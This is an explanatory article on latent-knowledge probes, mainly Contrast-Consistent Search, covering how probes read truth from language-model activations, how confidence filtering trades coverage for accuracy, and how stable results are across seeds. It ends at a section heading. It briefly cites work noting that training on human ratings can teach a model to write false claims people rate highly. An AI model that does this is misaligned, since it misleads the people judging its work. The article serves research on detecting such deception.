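# Latent-knowledge probes: how reliable their answers are and what filtering by confidence costs

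## What a latent-knowledge probe is and what filtering its answers means

A latent-knowledge probe is a small classifier that answers yes-no questions from a language model's internal computations rather than from the text the model writes. Researchers build these probes because a model sometimes writes a false answer even though its internal computations contain enough information to identify that answer as false. Some probes learn from questions with known answers. Unsupervised probes learn from the questions alone, which makes them usable when nobody knows the answers but also prone to learning the wrong thing. To reduce errors, researchers can give each answer a confidence score and discard those that score low, but this also removes some correct answers.

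### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. These vectors are called the model's activations. The model uses the last layer's vector to score every possible next token, and those scores determine what it writes. Users see only the text, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can record the activations at every layer.

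Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying what individual layers contribute. Write φ(x) for the activations that a chosen layer produces on a text x. The probe computes

p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

where θ is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b and leaves the model itself alone. Geometrically, θ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a text lies. If true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other, θ is a truth direction. The simplicity is deliberate. A linear probe can work out very little for itself, so when it separates true statements from false ones, the model must have done most of the work.

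Probing works on easy, labeled material. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a linear classifier that classified unambiguous truths and lies with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers.

### Why the written answer can differ

Latent knowledge is information encoded in a model that its written answers may not reveal. *Split Personality Training* (2026) traces the effort to extract it to work by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2021. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) uses a weak but measurable definition of knowledge: a model knows something at a given layer to the degree that a linear classifier can predict it from that layer's activations, whether or not the model uses the information.

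For example, language models make mistakes when asked which is larger, 5.7×10² or 580. But *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found that a single linear projection of the activations in several small models recovers the size of such numbers to within about 2.3%, at least on restricted synthetic text.

Other gaps come from the way models learn. A model trained to predict human writing picks up human errors, because a popular error can be the most likely continuation of a question. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) called these errors imitative falsehoods in *TruthfulQA* and wrote 817 questions to elicit them. GPT-3 warned that cracking your knuckles could cause arthritis. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, its smallest version said that mirrors reflect light, while its largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model tested in 2021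 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. That score is out of date, but the errors come from the training objective, which is not specific to GPT-3.

Misleading text in the prompt has a similar effect. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models a series of worked examples with systematically swapped labels, then a new item to classify. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, averaged 37.4% accuracy over 14 tasks. With every layer after the sixteenth switched off, it averaged 47.7%. When the examples were correct, switching off those layers lowered its accuracy by only about 1.5 points. So the late layers were replacing a better intermediate answer with one that followed the false pattern.

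Newer and larger models still have this problem. In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models examples that followed a pseudoscientific rule, then asked for the real answer. Among responses that matched either the real answer or the false rule, the share matching the real answer ranged from 13.56% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 55.08% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some early evidence suggests that a probe can get round this. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) put a string of wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. The accuracy of written answers from UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of an unsupervised probe on its activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But they noticed that a prefix of correctly answered questions had much the same effect,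 which weakens the test, because the odd format may have caused the drop rather than the falsehoods. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) also reports that when a few of the examples in a prompt are corrupt, the early-to-middle layers encode both the correct rule and the corrupt one, so a probe could read off either.

How much a model encodes beyond what it writes depends heavily on the question. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a few dozen labelled examples often estimated statistics better than the written answer did, in models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports little such advantage on general knowledge. A direction estimated from 50 labelled questions in each of 12 models did worse than the best way of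 reading the model's output in all 36 comparisons on three knowledge benchmarks, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. On TruthfulQA, the direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points, but had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the larger models. Probing therefore looks most useful where popular misconceptions pull the output away from the truth, and even there its advantage may not hold in larger models.

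### Why train a probe without answers

The probes in most of these comparisons learned from labelled examples, and where good labels exist there is little reason to do without them. But people cannot check the answers to some questions. Some of these questions have no labels, and others have labels that record what people believe. A probe trained on those labels may learn to predict human belief, including shared mistakes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) criticise unsupervised probes in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, but they agree that nobody has a list of what a model knows, only a list of what people think they know.

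Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, note that training on human labels can teach a model human mistakes, and that training on human ratings can teach it to write false claims that people rate highly. They expect both problems to grow as models take on work that people find harder to judge. One approach is to train a probe on easy questions with trustworthy labels and hope that it also works on hard ones. Another is to use no labels, as in Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which looks for a direction that gives the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question opposite and confident probabilities.

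Nothing in unsupervised training specifies truth as the target, so the probe may learn one of the many other properties that divide a set of texts in two.

### Three senses of "reliable"

Calling a probe reliable can mean different things, and each needs different evidence. It may mean that the probe's answers are mostly right, that its output depends on whether a statement is true rather than on another property that correlates with truth in the test questions, or that its confidence scores rank wrong answers below right ones.

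Farquhar and colleagues showed that a good score is weak evidence that a probe tracks truth. Unsupervised probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla were highly accurate on ordinary prompts about whether a film review was positive. The researchers then added one of two random words, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of each prompt and trained the probes again with the same method. Accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the probes now sorted the prompts by the random word. The method's success on the ordinary prompts showed only that sentiment was their most prominent feature.

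In another of their experiments, a character called Alice gives her opinion of each review. Two hypothetical versions of this set-up show that a probe can have one of the three properties without the other two. First, suppose the probe responds only to Alice's opinion, she is right about 90% of the reviews, and every answer gets the same confidence score. The probe is then right 90% of the time without using the reviews, but no filter on its scores can pick out the errors. Now suppose Alice is right only half the time but is emphatic exactly when she is right, and the probe's score rises with her emphasis. The probe still follows Alice and its answers are no more accurate than coin flips, but its scores rank right answers above wrong ones. A filter on those scores would work, but only for as long as Alice's emphasis matched her accuracy.

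A probe can track truth without giving correct answers or reliable confidence scores. Unsupervised training can find a direction that separates true statements from false ones without determining which end means "true". If the probe treats the wrong end as "true", nearly every answer is wrong, and the clearest mistakes get the highest confidence scores.

### Filter, coverage and selective accuracy

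A filter accepts an answer when its confidence score reaches a cut-off and discards it otherwise. The score might be, for example, the distance of the probe's probability from 0.5. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, set out the standard definitions. Let g(xᵢ) be the confidence score of the answer to question i, let τ be the cut-off, and let N be the number of questions. Then

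coverage(τ) = (number of answers with g(xᵢ) ≥ τ) / N

selective accuracy(τ) = (number of correct answers with g(xᵢ) ≥ τ) / (number of answers with g(xᵢ) ≥ τ)

Filtering can discard correct answers. The share of correct answers it keeps is coverage times selective accuracy, divided by the accuracy before filtering.

Take a probe that answers ten questions and gets seven right. From most to least confident, its scores are 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.69, 0.63, 0.58 and 0.52. The answers scored 0.90, 0.69 and 0.52 are wrong. Raising the cut-off removes one answer at a time:

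| Cut-off | Accepted | Correct among them | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 7 | 100% | 70.0% | 0 |
| 0.55 | 9 | 7 | 90% | 77.8% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 8 | 6 | 80% | 75.0% | 1 |
| 0.65 | 7 | 5 | 70% | 71.4% | 2 |
| 0.70 | 6 | 5 | 60% | 83.3% | 2 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 50% | 80.0% | 3 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 3 | 40% | 75.0% | 4 |
| 0.88 | 3 | 2 | 30% | 66.7% | 5 |
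| 0.92 | 2 | 2 | 20% | 100% | 5 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 100% | 6 |

Raising the cut-off can only lower coverage, but selective accuracy can rise or fall. The first step raises accuracy because it discards only one wrong answer. The next two steps lower it because they discard only correct answers. At 0.88 the accepted answers are less accurate than with no filter, because one of the three that remain is a confident mistake. A cut-off high enough to remove that mistake also removes five of the seven correct answers.

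A perfect ranking would put all seven correct answers first, so if the probe accepted seven answers, all seven would be correct. With the actual scores, five of the seven accepted answers are correct. In general, as Rabanser and Papernot explain, a classifier with accuracy a and a perfect ranking has a selective accuracy of 100% at any coverage up to a, and a/c at any larger coverage c.

### Ranking and calibration

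The usual summary of a ranking is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score places a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For a confidence score, the positive cases are the correct answers. The ten answers above form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/21, or 0.67.

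However, the AUROC doesn't show where in the ranking the errors fall, which anyone planning a strict filter needs to know. If the wrong answers in the table were ranked fifth, seventh and eighth, the AUROC would still be 14/21, but the four most confident answers would all be correct. In the original ranking, one of those four is wrong.

Calibration is a different property, which holds when a fraction t of the answers with score t are correct. For example, answers scored 0.80 should be right 80% of the time. The scores in the example are slightly too high, averaging 0.763 when only 70% of the answers are right. Moving every score a quarter of the way towards 0.5 lowers the average to 0.697. This is closer to the actual accuracy, but the filter doesn't improve, because the answers stay in the same order and a lower cut-off reproduces each row of the table. Rabanser and Papernot make the general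 point that any adjustment that preserves the order leaves the accepted answers at a given coverage unchanged. Calibrated scores can also be useless for filtering. If all ten answers had a score of 0.70, calibration would be perfect, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and the filter would have to accept every answer or none.

Researchers also use AUROC to grade how well a probe separates true statements from false ones. The positive cases are then true statements rather than correct answers, and a high AUROC does not imply high accuracy. Villuri and colleagues asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, after altering half of the conclusions so that they did not follow. The model always answered YES, so it was right half the time. A linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The difference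 between the model's own output scores for YES and NO also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.887, but all 1,200 differences fell on the YES side of the decision threshold. Moving the threshold alone raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Placing it at the median difference worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid.

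## Training a probe without labels

A statement and its negation can't both be true, and CCS uses this fact in place of labels. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" a probability of 0.1. Checking that the two probabilities add up to 1 doesn't require knowing where Paris is. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2022, argued that few features inside a language model other than truth would satisfy this constraint. Later work suggests that the method's success comes more from how it prepares its data than from the constraint.

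### Building contrast pairs

The first step turns each question qᵢ into a contrast pair by adding each of its two possible answers. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺ᵢ, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and x⁻ᵢ, "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one statement in each pair is true. Other opposite labels also work, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. For news articles with four possible topics, Burns and colleagues offered the right topic and a random wrong one as choice 1 and choice 2, in random order.

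The language model then processes both texts, and the researcher records the activations φ(x⁺ᵢ) and φ(x⁻ᵢ) at one layer, usually at the last token. By that token, the model has processed the question and the proposed answer.

### Subtracting the group means

The "Yes" and "No" versions of a question differ in their last word as well as in whether they are true, and the last word is usually much easier to detect. A probe that detected only the last word could give every "Yes" version a probability of 1 and every "No" version 0. Each pair's probabilities would add up to 1, but the probe would answer yes to every question.

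To prevent this, CCS subtracts from each activation the mean of its group:

φ̃(x⁺ᵢ) = φ(x⁺ᵢ) − μ⁺

φ̃(x⁻ᵢ) = φ(x⁻ᵢ) − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the mean activation over all "Yes" versions, and μ⁻ is the mean activation over all "No" versions. Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations but considered this less important.

For example, suppose that along some direction a final "Yes" adds 5 to a text's position and a final "No" subtracts 5, while truth adds 1 and falsehood subtracts 1. If the right answer to a question is yes, its "Yes" version lies at 6 and its "No" version at −6. If the right answer is no, they lie at 4 and −4. The "Yes" version is positive in both cases. If the right answer is yes for half the questions and no for the other half, the "Yes" versions have a mean of 5 and the "No" versions a mean of −5. Subtracting each group's mean leaves the "Yes" and "No" versions at 1 and −1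 when the right answer is yes, and at −1 and 1 when it is no, so only the effect of truth remains.

This depends on the training questions having a reasonable mix of yes and no answers. If the right answer to every question were yes, the group means would be 6 and −6, and subtracting them would leave zeros. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in all their datasets, and *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that CCS can fail without that balance. Someone who has no labels can't check whether the answers are balanced.

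### The two losses

The probe itself is the linear kind described earlier. It gives each half of the pair a probability of being true:

p⁺ᵢ = σ(θ·φ̃(x⁺ᵢ) + b)

p⁻ᵢ = σ(θ·φ̃(x⁻ᵢ) + b)

Training looks for the θ and b that minimise a loss with two parts, averaged over all n pairs:

L_consistency = [p⁺ᵢ − (1 − p⁻ᵢ)]²

L_confidence = [min(p⁺ᵢ, p⁻ᵢ)]²

L_CCS = (1/n) Σᵢ (L_consistency + L_confidence)

If the probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for a pair, they add up to 1.1 rather than 1, so the consistency loss is [0.9 − (1 − 0.2)]² = 0.01. The smaller output is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total loss is 0.05.

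A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent but useless. Its consistency loss is 0, but its confidence loss is 0.5² = 0.25, so its total loss is higher than that of the probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2. Using the confidence loss alone would also fail, because a probe could bring it to 0 by calling both halves of every pair false.

The original confidence loss has a small flaw, which Farquhar and colleagues corrected. It rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. As a result, a probe that ignores its input gets a lower total loss by always outputting 0.4 (0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20) than by always outputting 0.5. The corrected version squares the smallest of p⁺ᵢ, p⁻ᵢ, 1 − p⁺ᵢ and 1 − p⁻ᵢ, so it rewards outputs near 0 and near 1 equally.

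Burns and colleagues started from a random direction, adjusted θ and b over 1,000 passes through the data, and repeated this ten times because different starts can lead to different probes. They kept the run with the lowest loss, which can be computed without labels.

To answer a question, the trained probe averages its two estimates that the answer is yes:

p̃(qᵢ) = ½ [p⁺ᵢ + (1 − p⁻ᵢ)]

For outputs of 0.9 and 0.2, the average is (0.9 + (1 − 0.2))/2 = 0.85. The probe answers yes if the average is above 0.5. More recent extensions, such as *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025), use the same average.

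Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, pointed out that this rule is simpler than it looks. The average exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ᵢ is larger than p⁻ᵢ, and σ preserves order, so the probe answers yes exactly when

θ·(φ̃(x⁺ᵢ) − φ̃(x⁻ᵢ)) > 0

The constant b cancels out, so only the difference between the two halves of a pair matters. CCS therefore requires only that the true half of each pair lie further along θ than the false half, even if no single boundary separates all the true statements from all the false ones. When Fry and colleagues plotted activations from one model, the probe's 0.5 boundary didn't separate true statements from false ones cleanly. They recommend against treating the probe's outputs as probabilities.

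### Which end means "true"

Reversing the signs of θ and b turns every output p into 1 − p. A pair with outputs 0.9 and 0.1 becomes 0.1 and 0.9. The loss stays at 0.01, but the answer changes from yes to no. The loss therefore doesn't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false", and reversing the signs of a probe that is right 80% of the time makes it right 20% of the time.

Burns and colleagues computed the accuracy for both orientations of the probe and reported the higher figure. This uses the test labels to make one binary choice, and it prevents the reported accuracy from falling below 50%. Without this choice, random directions should average 50%, because each direction is as likely as its opposite. Fry and colleagues, who also took the better orientation, found that random directions averaged 63.9% over five datasets, compared with 71.1% for CCS and 86.7% for supervised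 probes. CCS therefore beat random directions by about 7 points, rather than the 21 points that a 50% baseline would suggest.

Later researchers have mostly kept using labels for this step. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) calls the problem "sign ambiguity" and reverses any probe with an AUROC below 0.5 on a labelled validation set. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues chose the orientation with the higher AUROC. They also probed the layer where CCS had worked best on a set of maths problems, which also requires labels to identify.

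Burns and colleagues proposed a way to tell which end of the probe's scale means "true" without using labels. Suppose the probe puts two statements at opposite ends. If one is true and the other false, joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The end where the probe puts the "and" statement is therefore the false end. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used this logic in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

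The difficulty is that the probe has to work on compound sentences, which may not appear in its training data. *CCS on compound sentences* describes about 500 evaluations and reports that probes trained on simple sentences are unlikely to work on compound ones in Llama 2 70B, though there is some transfer in Llama 3 70B. If the probe's output on a compound sentence is unrelated to whether the sentence is true, that output gives no information about the probe's orientation.

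A few trustworthy labels may be a better solution if they are available. If a probe is right on 75% of questions in its better orientation, a majority vote over 15 randomly chosen labelled questions picks the wrong orientation about 2% of the time. But if the probe is right on only 55%, the same vote picks the wrong one about 35% of the time.

### The first results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including sentiment, news topics, story endings, common sense and reading comprehension. They used 1,000 questions from most datasets, with 60% for training and the rest for testing, and phrased each task in about nine ways. They compared the probe's answers with the model's own, adjusted to split evenly between the two options ("calibrated zero-shot"). They also trained a probe on the same activations with the correct labels, as a supervised ceiling.

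| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mean of these five | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

The means exclude T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. In the other five models, CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' own answers and the supervised ceiling. Most of that gain came from T5. Without it, the average gain falls from 4 points to less than 2.

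CCS was also less sensitive to phrasing. The standard deviation of its accuracy across phrasings averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the model's own answers. Probes also often worked on tasks they weren't trained on. Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than probes trained and tested on the same dataset. This is evidence against the idea that each probe learns a quirk of one dataset. However, Burns and colleagues subtracted the group means separately for each new dataset, so using a probe on a new task requires a batch of unlabelled questions from that task.

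The best-known result comes from the misleading-prefix test described earlier, in which the prefix lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's written answers by 9.5 points but did not hurt the probe. The prefix included a question about the square root of a banana, with 42 as the answer. None of the other five models lost more than 3 points on their written answers, so the result depends on one model. It also depends on using activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which processes the input. When the probe used activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, the prefix lowered the probe's accuracy from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as for the written answers.

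### The top principal component

A simpler method gets similar results from the same contrast pairs. It starts from the differences that decide a CCS probe's answers:

dᵢ = φ̃(x⁺ᵢ) − φ̃(x⁻ᵢ)

It then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, which statisticians call the top principal component:

w = the vector of length 1 that maximises Σᵢ (w·dᵢ)²

The method answers yes when w·dᵢ is positive. It has no consistency or confidence loss, but it has the same orientation problem, since w and −w fit equally well.

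Burns and colleagues reported a mean accuracy of 70.1% for the principal component method, about one percentage point below CCS. Fry and colleagues found it more accurate than CCS, at 73.1% versus 71.1%.

The two methods also tend to agree on individual questions. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. Farquhar and colleagues calculated this expected agreement from the actual accuracies for each combination of model and dataset, and CCS and the principal component always agreed more often than expected. They concluded that the consistency constraint probably has little effect, because the principal component does not use it.

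There are two problems with that inference. Both methods use the same activations, so they should find the same questions easy or hard, and this alone would make them agree more than independent methods. And the principal component doesn't entirely ignore consistency, as the research group EleutherAI showed with a standard identity:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Let A and B be the positions of a pair's two halves along some direction. The difference A − B varies most along directions where A and B each vary a lot and one tends to be high when the other is low. The second condition is a loose form of the consistency constraint.

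CCS and the principal component give similar answers, but their directions differ. Fry and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of only 0.17 between the two directions, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. This is possible because very different directions can put most pairs in the same order in a space with a thousand or more dimensions. Fry and colleagues concluded that CCS succeeds because of the contrast pairs rather than its particular loss.

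### What each loss contributes

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two losses separately. They trained probes on the middle layer of Llama-2-7b, 30 times per dataset, using the corrected confidence loss. On five datasets where CCS works well, the mean accuracies were:

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
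| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDB film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency loss, which gives CCS its name, contributes little to the probe's performance on these datasets. Most of the performance comes from the confidence loss, although its stated purpose is only to rule out the probe that always outputs 0.5.

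Schouten and Bloem checked whether the consistency loss is enough on its own once the probe that always outputs 0.5 is ruled out. A linear probe with no constant b outputs 0.5 for every training text if its θ has zero length or points in a direction along which the training activations are all zero. Such directions always exist when there are fewer training texts than dimensions. Schouten and Bloem ruled out both cases and trained with the consistency loss alone, but accuracy still ranged from 58% to 74%. So the confidence loss must do something besides ruling out that probe.

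One explanation is that the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. The confidence loss is low when outputs are close to 0 or 1, which requires θ·φ̃(x) to be far from zero. If the length of θ is fixed, θ must point in a direction where the activations are spread out. Measurements on the IMDB reviews supported this explanation. Probes trained on consistency alone had almost no component along the main directions of variation, while probes trained on confidence alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first of these directions. CCS probes, which are trained on both, fell in between.

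This pull helps partly because contrast pairs differ mainly in truth, so truth is often among the main directions of variation. It also corrects a defect in the consistency loss, which can favor a direction that doesn't distinguish the two halves of a pair. For example, if the halves lie at 3 and −2 along one direction, nearly opposite, the outputs are 0.953 and 0.119 and the consistency loss is about 0.005. If both lie at 0.01 along another direction, the outputs are both 0.5025 and the loss is 0.000025. The second loss is about 200 times lower only because everything along that direction is close to zero.

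Schouten and Bloem therefore argue that consistency should be relative, meaning that the sum of the two halves should be small compared with their size. The confidence loss achieves this only roughly, and it favours high-variance directions even when the contrast between the halves lies in other directions.

### Solving for the direction directly

Relative consistency leads to a problem with an exact solution. For a direction n of length 1, let uᵢ and vᵢ be the positions of the two halves of pair i, after subtracting the group means. If the halves cancel out, the sums uᵢ + vᵢ are small. To judge whether they are small relative to the positions themselves, subtract one total from the other:

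Σᵢ (uᵢ + vᵢ)² − Σᵢ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²) = 2 Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ

The result is very negative when the halves lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. In the example above it is 2 × 3 × (−2) = −12 for the useful direction and +0.0002 for the useless one.

Now put the activations of the "Yes" versions in the rows of a matrix X⁺ and those of the "No" versions in the rows of X⁻. The quantity to minimise becomes

2 Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ = nᵀMn, where M = (X⁺)ᵀX⁻ + (X⁻)ᵀX⁺

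M is symmetric, so the best n is one of its eigenvectors, the directions that M stretches, shrinks or reverses without turning:

Mn = λn

The eigenvalue λ equals nᵀMn when n has length 1, so the solution is the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue. Standard software can compute this eigenvector without random starts or repeated adjustments. Using the differences uᵢ − vᵢ instead of the sums gives the same eigenvectors in reverse order.

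This also shows how the method relates to the principal component, which maximises

Σᵢ (uᵢ − vᵢ)² = Σᵢ (uᵢ² + vᵢ²) − 2 Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ

The first term rewards variation of any kind, and the second rewards opposition between the halves. The eigenproblem keeps only the second.

Schouten and Bloem also tried dividing the two totals instead of subtracting them. The ratio Σ(uᵢ + vᵢ)² / Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) is 0 when every pair cancels exactly and 2 when the halves of every pair coincide. It is about 0.08 for the useful direction in the example and 2 for the useless one. Minimising it leads to a similar eigenproblem. They tested both versions with activations from the answer itself and from the full stop after it:

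| Dataset and token | CCS (median) | Principal component | Difference version | Ratio version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities, answer | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| IMDB, answer | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| SNLI, answer | 86% | 77% | 82% | 73% |
| RTE, answer | 50% | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| Number comparisons, full stop | 92% | 56% | 93% | 94% |
| Locations of cities, full stop | 98% | 51% | 99% | 99% |
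| Amazon reviews, full stop | 93% | 53% | 93% | 93% |

Both versions matched CCS almost exactly on the datasets where CCS reliably worked. Like CCS, they did poorly on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On SNLI, a similar test, they did worse than a typical CCS probe with activations from the answer, but slightly better with activations from the full stop (87% for both, against 85%). With activations from the full stop, the first principal component failed on three datasets, apparently because the direction with the most variation was not the truth direction. On the cities dataset, the second principal component was 97% accurate.

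Dropping the reward for variation may not always help. EleutherAI had built a similar closed-form method with separate weights for variation, negation consistency, agreement between paraphrases, and labels. They tested it on the Quirky Models benchmark, a set of fine-tuned models that make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt and answer truthfully when "Alice" does. They trained the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on separating true from false on hard ones with Bob. Rewarding variation helped, and rewarding negation consistency hurt when results were averaged over all layers. But the differences were small. The best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for a method equivalent to the principal component and 0.63 for a simple probe trained with labels.

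The exact solution doesn't determine the orientation either, because if n is an eigenvector, so is −n. Someone still has to decide which one points towards "true".

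## Checking that the probe gives the same answers when it is trained again

A CCS probe depends on its random initialization, the layer and token that supply the activations, and the wording of the prompt, none of which affect whether an answer is true. If changing one of these changes many of the answers, some of the answers must be wrong. Retraining the probe tests for this without labels.

### Comparing runs without labels

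The check is to retrain the probe with one choice changed at a time and record its answers to the same test questions. Two runs may find the same direction with opposite signs, so if a run disagrees with the original on more than half of the questions, its answers should be reversed before they are compared.

When two probes give opposite answers to a yes-no question, exactly one of them is right. So if they disagree on a share D of the questions, their average accuracy is at most 1 − D/2. With more than two probes, the limit is the share of probes that give the majority answer, averaged over the questions. For example, if five probes agree on 80 of 100 questions and split three to two on the other 20, their average accuracy is at most 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92%. High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since all five probes could give the same wrong answer to every question.

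Most studies report how much accuracy varies between training runs, which is a weaker test than checking whether the answers match. Two probes that are each right half the time may give identical answers or opposite ones. But a large gap in accuracy does imply disagreement. A probe that is right on 86% of the questions and one that is right on 49% must disagree on at least 37% of them.

### Random seeds

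A seed fixes the random direction that training starts from. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS with 30 seeds on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over the seeds, with activations from the answer and from the full stop after it:

| Dataset | Answer | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100% ± 0 | 91% ± 0 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% ± 0 | 100% ± 1 |
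| Locations of cities | 99% ± 0 | 99% ± 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 93% ± 0 | 93% ± 0 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87% ± 0 | 87% ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank (school science) | 79% ± 10 | 82% ± 16 |
| SNLI | 71% ± 14 | 85% ± 6 |
| COPA (plausible causes and effects) | 59% ± 6 | 48% ± 2 |
| RTE | 54% ± 6 | 54% ± 7 |

The seed hardly affects accuracy on simple facts and reviews, but it matters a great deal on SNLI. The mean doesn't show how accuracy varies between runs, but Schouten and Bloem also report the lowest, median and highest accuracy over 30 seeds. These are 49%, 86% and 90% for SNLI with activations from the answer, and 48%, 93% and 94% for EntailmentBank with activations from the full stop. A typical run therefore does well, but an unlucky run can do no better than chance. Keeping the run with the lowest loss out of ten, as Burns and colleagues do, might avoid some of these failures.

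Farquhar and colleagues found a similar split on Chinchilla, with 50 seeds per method. Their prompts asked for the topic of a text and included examples in which Alice deliberately gave wrong answers about companies. The CCS probes differed only in their random start, but on new texts about companies, almost half gave the answer Alice would have given, and most of the rest gave the right one. The top principal component, which doesn't need a random start, stayed accurate.

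The exact solution to CCS described earlier has no seed either, so it gives the same answers every time it is trained on the same data. A better check is to train it on different random halves of the questions. Its consistency doesn't make it more accurate. On the datasets where CCS varied, the exact solution's accuracy generally fell between those of the worst and best CCS runs.

### Eigenvalues as a warning

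The exact solution gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the two halves of the contrast pairs oppose each other along it. The probe uses the direction with the strongest opposition, but Schouten and Bloem suggest looking at the others too. If the pairs differ in only one feature, one eigenvalue should be much larger in magnitude than the rest, so the lack of a dominant eigenvalue is a warning that the pairs may differ in several.

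Suppose the two leading eigenvalues are −100 and −12, where more negative is better. The first direction is clearly best, since a direction halfway between the two scores only −56. If both eigenvalues are −40, every mixture of the two directions also scores −40, so the data don't favor any of them. CCS has a similar objective, so the direction it finds may then depend on its random start.

The eigenvalues for the nine datasets fit this explanation. For the Amazon reviews, one eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest. For COPA, two were, and for SNLI the eigenvalues declined gradually. In general, the eigenvalues were more similar in size on datasets where CCS was less reliable.

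The model may have the information even when the list is flat. On COPA, the direction with the largest eigenvalue seemed to follow sentiment, while the second was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS runs (68%). Similarly, on RTE, the first principal component was 49% accurate and the second 68%. But we need labels to know that the second direction is better.

The evidence for this diagnostic comes from one layer of one model, and Schouten and Bloem judged the lists by eye, without a cut-off. Also, a single large eigenvalue shows only that one feature dominates, and that feature might not be truth.

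### Layers and token positions

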